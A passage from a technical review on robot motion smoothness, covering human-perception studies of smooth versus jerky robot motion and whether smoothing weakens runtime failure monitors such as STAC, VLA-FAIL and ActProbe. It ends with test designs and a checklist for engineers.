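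The effect on how safe people felt was less consistent. In *Human Preferences in Industrial Human-Robot Interactions*, Huber, Lenz and colleagues used the industrial arm with almost equal top speeds, 1.67 and 1.74 metres per second. People again reacted faster to minimum-jerk motion (0.69 against 0.86 seconds), but they felt about equally safe with both types of motion. The lower speed or the absence of shaking may therefore have made people feel safer with the humanoid's minimum-jerk motion.

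People can also rate a motion as more comfortable without rating it as significantly more predictable. Huber, Radrich and colleagues had 30 people receive cubes from the humanoid using three motions of equal duration, two minimum-jerk and one trapezoidal. People rated the minimum-jerk motions as more comfortable, at 6.6 and 6.5 out of 8 against 5.9 for the trapezoidal one. Ratings of safety and predictability didn't differ significantly between the motions. A designer who asked only about comfort might have concluded that people could predict the smoother robot better.

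### The last part of the movement

*Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025) came closest to changing smoothness alone. In virtual reality, 24 people used a hand-held tool to take a peg from a robot, and the analysis included 19 of them. The peg travelled in a straight line with one of four speed profiles: minimum jerk, constant speed, constant acceleration, or a movement that stopped halfway and started again.

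People brought the tool closer to the peg with the minimum-jerk and two-part profiles than with the other two, and then needed less extra movement to pick it up. The two-part movement is not smooth overall, but it slows down gradually at the end, so Keenan and Dessing suggest that the benefit comes mainly from the final slowdown. For a robot that hands things over, an engineer may get most of the benefit by smoothing only the end of the movement.

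The slow start of the minimum-jerk movement did no clear harm. People started later with constant acceleration, which covers only 4% of the distance in the first fifth of the time. Keenan and Dessing list no such delay for minimum jerk compared with constant speed.

A further experiment with the same people kept the motion smooth and varied only when it revealed what they had to do. The robot turned the peg to its final angle before, during or after the first half of its approach, always with a minimum-jerk rotation. Even though the rotation was always smooth, people took longer to reach the peg and missed it more often when the robot turned it in the second half than when it started turning it earlier.

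### Speed, surprise and stress

Some studies often cited in this area didn't test smoothness. In *Auswirkung von Autonomie und Geschwindigkeit in der virtuellen Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*, Koppenborg, Lungfiel and colleagues (2013) had 28 people inspect parts alongside a virtual industrial robot. The robot moved at 75 or 140 centimetres per second and followed either a repeating path or one that kept changing.

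People took 4.3 seconds per inspection with the repeating path and 4.9 with the changing one, a difference just short of statistical significance. The higher speed raised their effort rating from 40.7 to 44.7. A later article, *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration* (2017), seems to cover the same experiment and adds that faster motion made people more anxious. Predictability in this work means that people can learn the robot's path by repetition, which could also be true of a jittery robot.

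*Relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024) also varied the robot's speed. In the study, 25 people did an assembly task with a YuMi, a robot designed to work beside people. At the higher speed, they thought they could be more productive, but their workload was higher.

Bodily responses can show whether people get used to a motion. In *Unpredictable Robot Movements Lead to Human Discomfort*, Van der Hoeven describes two virtual-reality experiments at Toyohashi University of Technology in which a mobile robot approached people in a corridor. When the robot moved steadily in a straight line, people's skin conductance, a sign of arousal, fell over repeated encounters. When it stopped and restarted unexpectedly, they felt more discomfort and their skin conductance stayed high. These reactions may have little to do with jerk, since a robot could brake and restart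 very gently and still surprise people.

People like smooth motion. In *The Influence Of Demographic Variation On The Perception Of Industrial Robot Movements*, Hostettler (2024) showed 930 people pairs of videos of a robot arm. A majority in every group by age, sex, region, education and experience preferred the smooth movement to the "nervous" one. The question was which movement people preferred, so the result doesn't show whether they could predict it. In *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* (2018), people preferred a large robot that slowed gradually as it approached to one that slowed abruptly. The second robot also came in faster, so speed may explain that preference.

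The table shows what else changed in the studies that did vary smoothness.

| Study | Speed or duration | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues, humanoid | Top speed differed by half | Straight or curved |
| Huber and colleagues, industrial arm | Top speeds nearly equal | Straight or curved |
| Huber and colleagues, three kinds of motion | Same duration | Different |
| Kuz and colleagues | Duration not stated | Same |
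| Keenan and Dessing | Same duration, different top speeds | Same |
| *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* | Approach speed differed | Not stated |

### From hand-written motion to learned policies

The robots in these experiments followed formulas, recorded human movements or planned paths. None used a policy trained for smoothness, so the experiments support the claim about learned controllers only by analogy.

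The analogy is weak because "smooth" has two meanings. In the handover studies, it means the robot starts and stops gradually over several tenths of a second. Training for smoothness mainly removes rapid back-and-forth changes from the commands, which people may not be able to see. In the earlier comparison of smoothness measures, the 40 Hz ripple in acceleration moves a machine by less than two thousandths of a millimetre. The 1 Hz swing moves it by 2.5 centimetres, yet the swing's smoothness score is four times better. A training penalty could therefore greatly improve the score without changing what onlookers see, although they might hear the motors run more quietly.

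Smoothing is more likely to help when the unsmoothed policy makes large visible movements. On Ahn and colleagues' real robot arm, for example, the unsmoothed policy swung around its target, so an onlooker would probably have found the smoothed policies easier to follow.

The results also shouldn't be applied to drones or vehicles without separate tests. People near a drone react to its noise and the air it moves as well as its path. Passengers in a vehicle feel jerk and may have to brace against it, so a ride can be uncomfortable even if they know exactly where the vehicle is going.

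### An observer test

A team can test prediction directly by showing people clips that stop before the robot reaches its goal:

1. Choose four goals that the robot can reach from the same starting position, so that guessing gives 25% correct answers.
2. Train several policies with smoothing and several without, and record each one moving to every goal.
3. Pair smoothed and unsmoothed recordings with the same goal and nearly the same path, duration and top speed. Set the permitted differences before anyone sees the clips.
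4. Cut the clips at fixed times, for example after 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds of a 1.2-second movement.
5. Show the clips in random order without saying which policy is running. Ask each observer to name the goal and say how sure they are.
6. In a separate set of clips, tell observers the goal and ask them to mark where the hand will be half a second later. Measure the error in centimetres.
7. Ask about comfort and feeling safe in separate questions after full-length clips.

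Asking observers to name the robot's goal tests legibility, and asking them to mark its next position tests predictability. The motion should be cut off at fixed times rather than fixed distances, because a cut at 20% of the distance would hide the effect of a slow start. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating between policies within one session and not telling the evaluator which is running, which also matters here if observers watch a real robot.

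Matching the recordings isolates the effect of smoothness on people's predictions, but it may leave out the runs in which smoothing changed the robot's behaviour most. The team should therefore repeat the test with an unmatched random sample, including runs in which the robot hesitated, changed course or failed, to find out whether people can predict how the robot will behave in use.

If observers name the goal correctly 60% of the time with one policy and 70% with the other, detecting the difference takes about 360 answers per policy at each cut, or 30 people each judging 12 clips per policy at each cut. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the analysis should compare each observer's results for the two kinds of policy, and a small pilot should check whether 30 people are enough.

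The pass mark should depend on how long people need to get out of the way. If they need 0.6 seconds and the reach lasts 1.2 seconds, only answers from clips of 0.6 seconds or less count. The team could require, for example, that observers name the right goal in at least 90% of the clips cut at 0.6 seconds.

If people feel safer with the smoothed policy but can't predict it any better, that is a warning sign, because they may stand closer to the robot or watch it less carefully. The team should therefore also measure how far people stay from the robot under each policy, using a virtual robot or one that moves too slowly and lightly to hurt them.

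## Checking whether smoothing hides failures

Someone who watches a robot less carefully because it moves smoothly may miss the first sign of a fault. Erratic motion is a symptom that operators notice and several automatic monitors measure. If smoothing removes that symptom without fixing the fault, the robot fails as often as before but with less warning.

### Curing the cause or suppressing the sign

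Smoothing hides a failure when it removes the jitter but not its cause. If a policy jitters because a sensor is failing, a filter after the policy makes the commands look normal while the sensor gets worse. Switching off exploration noise that was left on hides nothing, because the noise itself was causing the jitter.

Making the policy less sensitive does some of both. Suppose a sensor's typical error is 0.005 when it is healthy and 0.02 when it is failing, and the machine's ordinary motion changes the command by about 0.05 anyway. Independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives these typical variations in the command:

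| Policy | Healthy sensor | Failing sensor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 20 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity of 2 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 1.3 |

The less sensitive policy handles the noise better, because the failing sensor moves its command by only 0.04 instead of 0.4. But its command is a poor indicator of the sensor's condition. If the sensor later stops working, low sensitivity can't make up for the missing readings, and the operator will have had little warning.

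An engineer can test whether smoothing reduces harm or only hides the signs of a fault by causing the same fault on purpose with and without smoothing. If the machine moves more steadily with smoothing, a lower failure rate shows that smoothing has reduced the harm, while an unchanged rate shows that it has only hidden the signs.

### Erratic and consistent failures

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, divided robot failures into two groups. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan. In a consistent failure, which they call a task progression failure, it sticks to a plan that doesn't work, for example by stalling or by putting an object in the wrong place.

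Their system, Sentinel, has a separate monitor for each group. The one for erratic failures, STAC, works with policies that predict action chunks:

1. The policy predicts, say, 16 actions, and the robot executes the first 8.
2. The policy predicts another 16. The first 8 of these cover the same moments as the 8 old actions that the robot hasn't executed.
3. STAC draws many predictions each time and measures how much the two sets differ over the shared moments.
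4. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The threshold is the total that 95% of successful test runs stayed below. Adding up the differences lets STAC detect mild jitter that lasts. If an ordinary run has a difference of 0.1 at each of 20 predictions, its total is 2. With a threshold of 2.5, a run with differences of 0.2 sets off the alarm at the 13th prediction.

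In a simulated task where two mobile robots close a box, STAC caught 99% of the erratic failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successful runs. In tests where changed conditions led mainly to consistent failures, it caught only 44%.

Sentinel's other monitor uses a vision-language model to check from video whether the robot is making progress. Running both monitors together raised detection of the consistent failures to 93%, but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7%. The video model can't simply replace STAC, because it caught only 77% of the erratic failures in the box task and took 14 seconds on average to respond.

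Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on 20 runs of a real robot pushing a chair, of which 10 failed.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Video model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

With only ten failures, STAC's true detection rate on this task could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) adds that the two groups may not cover every failure, and that Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them.

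These results make the worry about smoothing plausible. If smoothing turned erratic failures into consistent ones, a monitor like STAC could go from catching nearly all of them to catching fewer than half. But the study compared different failures, not the same failures with and without smoothing, so it doesn't show that smoothing has this effect.

### Two plans that cancel out

A vehicle moves at 1 metre per second towards an obstacle that is half a metre wide and 2 metres ahead. Its policy makes a new plan every half second. The plans alternate between steering left and right at 0.2 metres per second, starting with left.

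If the vehicle follows each plan in turn, it drifts 10 centimetres to the left, then 10 centimetres back, and hits the obstacle after two seconds. If software averages each new plan with the previous one, the sideways command becomes

(0.2 − 0.2) / 2 = 0

as soon as there are two plans. From then on, the vehicle drives straight ahead with a perfectly smooth command and hits the obstacle too.

The vehicle collides either way, but weaving gives a warning. The weaving vehicle's command first reverses 1.5 seconds before the impact, and a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² needs only 0.2 seconds to stop. The averaged command gives no such warning. The slow video model wouldn't help here, because it would answer long after the crash. Agia and colleagues assume that consistent failures don't need an urgent response, which is reasonable for a stalled arm but not for a vehicle heading towards an obstacle.

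The warning is still present in the raw predictions, which differ by 0.4 at every moment where they overlap. A monitor can use this warning if the software logs each plan before blending it with others.

The choice of monitor matters even then. Suppose each prediction is equally likely to go left or right. STAC compares the whole distribution of predictions, which is the same each time, so it may detect no change. A monitor that compares the specific plans the robot received would detect a change whenever the direction switched.

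Real-time chunking makes disagreement between chunks harder to log, because it fits each new chunk to the old one before a monitor can compare them. An engineer could log how strongly the method corrects each new chunk, or occasionally generate a second chunk without the correction and compare it with the old chunk.

### What other monitors read

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor of the commands with a monitor of the network's internals, and tests both on two vision-language-action models, X-VLA and π0.5.

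The first monitor compares overlapping plans for the position of the robot's hand and divides the disagreement by the distance the hand is about to cover. A disagreement of 1 centimetre counts as 0.5 if the planned movement spans 2 centimetres, but only 0.05 if it spans 20. Smoothing that shrank the movements and the disagreements by the same factor would therefore leave this score unchanged.

The second monitor takes the network's internal values just before its last layer and measures how far they are from their average in training, relative to their usual spread. It can detect an unfamiliar situation even when the commands look smooth. The table shows the share of failures caught on three of the real tasks.

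| Task and model | Plan disagreement | Internal values | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, X-VLA | 40% | 96% | 96% |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 82% | 3% | 82% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 17% | 24% | 33% |

The exact percentages could easily change because each threshold came from only 20 successful runs. One unusual run could raise a threshold and make the monitor miss many failures. The general pattern is easier to trust. Plan disagreement worked well when the robot made fast, jerky movements, and the internal values tended to work better when it repeated a failed attempt or fell back on a default movement. Both signals can miss failures where the robot confidently stops or ignores its instructions.

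*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) depends most directly on the commands. It trains a small network on the disagreement between overlapping chunks and the overall size of the commands in the latest chunk. Unlike Sentinel and VLA-FAIL, it needs failed runs to train on. After the first quarter of a run, it rated a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one 75.8% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. On tasks it hadn't trained on, it was 9% ahead of the strongest overall rival.

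On a real humanoid, ActProbe classified only 11 of 24 runs correctly, when random guessing would get about 12. The two other monitors tested did worse, with 5 and 1. This was a hard test because ActProbe was trained only in simulation, on a different robot, but the results give no reason to rely on it for safety on a new robot.

Some policies output one action at a time and so have no overlapping chunks to compare. For these, ActProbe uses the squared difference between successive actions. CATS and many reward penalties reduce this quantity, so a strong penalty could shrink the warning signal whether or not the policy was about to fail. Averaging conflicting plans would also affect ActProbe's other signal, the overall size of a chunk. A chunk of 16 leftward actions of size 0.2 has an overall size of √16 × 0.2 = 0.8, but averaging it with an equal rightward chunk gives a size of zero.

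In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested smoothness as a warning sign of failure. Their framework, FAIL-Detect, can use many scores, including SPARC, the spectral measure of smoothness, applied to the predicted commands. They expected SPARC to help because robots often jitter when they fail in unfamiliar conditions.

The most reliable score, logpZO, uses the policy's observations rather than its commands. It learns what observations look like in successful runs and flags unusual ones, such as those after an object slips out of the gripper. It was among the three most accurate scores in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons. Even the best score for each setting averaged only about 76% accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots, with failures and successes weighted equally.

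Xu and colleagues also found that STAC, when used without the video monitor it is paired with, usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have finished. Losing such a late warning to smoothing would matter little. Their best scores came from observations, which a filter on the commands doesn't directly change.

The next table sets out what smoothing would probably do to each signal. These are inferences from how the monitors work, not test results.

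| Signal | Smoothing in training | Smoothing after the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between plans (STAC, VLA-FAIL, ActProbe) | May weaken it | No direct effect if the monitor gets the raw plans |
| Size of the commands (ActProbe) | May weaken it | No direct effect if the monitor gets the raw plans |
| Smoothness of the commands (SPARC in FAIL-Detect) | Probably weakens it most | No direct effect if the monitor gets the raw plans |
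| Internal values (VLA-FAIL) | Unclear, because retraining changes them | No direct effect |
| Observations (logpZO in FAIL-Detect) | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
| Video of the task (Sentinel) | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |

Monitors that don't read commands can also miss failures. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and points out that a score taken from the policy itself measures how reliable or familiar the behaviour is to that policy, so a familiar-looking failure can go undetected. It also notes that a smooth movement can fail its task and a jerky one can succeed, which is a reason not to use roughness as the only alarm, even on an unsmoothed robot.

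### Fewer failures or fewer warnings

The best reply to the worry that smoothing hides failures is that a policy trained for smoothness may fail less often, leaving a monitor fewer failures to detect. In Ahn and colleagues' tests on a real arm, for example, the smoothed policies stayed near the target far more often than the unsmoothed one.

The most important measure is the share of runs that fail without an alarm, which is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the monitor misses. Suppose an unsmoothed policy fails in 20% of runs and its monitor catches 90% of the failures. Then 20% × 10% = 2% of runs fail without an alarm. If a smoothed policy fails in only 5% of runs but its monitor catches half of the failures, 2.5% of runs fail without an alarm. The smoothed policy fails far less often overall but slightly more often without an alarm. It would fail less often on both measures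 if its monitor caught more than 60% of the failures.

Recalibrating the monitor may also recover part of the lost detection. In the earlier example, STAC's threshold was 2.5, an ordinary run totalled 2 and a jittery one totalled 4. If smoothing halves every difference, the jittery run totals 2 and never sets off the alarm. With a new threshold of 1.25, based on successful runs of the smoothed policy, the monitor would again catch it at the 13th prediction.

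An engineer who forgets to recalibrate may not notice the problem, because false alarms would become rarer. STAC has a proven limit on false alarms for runs like those used for calibration, but no such limit on missed failures. Agia explains that limiting those would require calibrating on failed runs too.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

The studies of Sentinel, VLA-FAIL, ActProbe and FAIL-Detect tested policies that learned from demonstrations. Most of these policies predict chunks of actions and can output different actions for the same observation. Most controllers in the research on smoothing penalties learned by reinforcement learning and output one action at a time. Applying the monitoring results to these controllers is therefore an inference, and a fairly weak one for STAC, which needs overlapping predictions.

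A monitor that compares expected motion with measured motion would suit these controllers better. For example, RAPT, designed for walking humanoids, predicts the next joint readings from recent readings and actions. Seligmann and colleagues adapted it to robot arms and found it somewhat less accurate on average than VLA-FAIL, though it did better on one of their tasks with both models. Smoother commands might even help this kind of monitor, because ordinary motion would be easier to predict and a weak motor or an unexpected load would stand out more.

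The *MonoRace* drone's check for implausible accelerometer readings is a similar, simple monitor, and it doesn't depend on the motor commands being rough.

### The experiment that would settle it

The monitoring studies keep the policy the same and compare monitors. To find out whether smoothing hides failures, an experiment has to keep the faults and monitors the same and change the smoothing:

1. Train several policies without smoothing and several with a training penalty. Also run the unsmoothed policies with a filter or blending after them, so that the results separate smoothing in training from smoothing afterwards.
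2. Choose faults with different causes, such as growing sensor noise, a frozen reading, extra delay, a weak motor, an unfamiliar load and an obstacle straight ahead.
3. Start each fault at the same moment and from the same state for every version.
4. Set every monitor's threshold separately for each version, so that all have the same false-alarm rate, such as 5%. Repeat the analysis with the old thresholds to see what happens if nobody recalibrates.
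5. Record whether the run failed, whether an alarm came, and how long before the harm it came. Count an alarm as useful only if there was still time to stop.
6. Have observers watch the same runs with a stop button, without knowing which version is running.

The main result should be the number of failures without a useful alarm per 1,000 runs, because smoothing can lower this number by preventing failures and raise it by removing warnings. A separate comparison should cover the runs in which both the smoothed and unsmoothed versions fail, to show how smoothing affects the warning when it doesn't prevent the failure.

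The experiment needs about 62 failures per version to show a drop in the detection rate from 90% to 70%. That takes about 310 runs per version if the faults cause failure in 20% of runs, and about 1,240 if they cause it in 5%. Most of the runs should therefore be in simulation, with a smaller set of faults tested on hardware.

### A checklist for smoothed controllers

Until such results exist for a particular machine, an engineer can reduce the risk of hidden failures in several ways:

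- **Find the cause first.** Run the tests for the common causes of jitter before smoothing, and write down which cause the smoothing is meant to address.
- **Monitor the raw output.** Of the three signals in the log, the policy's raw output is the one to use for roughness alarms. For action chunks, keep each prediction as it was before blending.
- **Recalibrate after every change.** A new penalty weight, filter cut-off or blending rule needs new alarm thresholds, based on successful runs with that setting.
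- **Add a monitor that doesn't use commands.** Motor temperature, current, sensor checks and task progress can reveal faults that leave the commands smooth.
- **Match the alarm to the hazard.** A video model that answers in 14 seconds may be fast enough for a stalled arm, but a moving vehicle needs a direct check of the distance to obstacles.
- **Cause faults on purpose.** Before deployment, freeze a sensor, add noise or delay, and confirm that an alarm comes early enough to stop the machine.
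- **Track roughness over weeks.** A slow rise in the raw smoothness score on the same task can indicate a wearing part or a failing sensor, even if every run succeeds.
- **Tell the operators.** People who learned to spot trouble on the unsmoothed machine need to know that calm motion is no longer good evidence that it is working properly.
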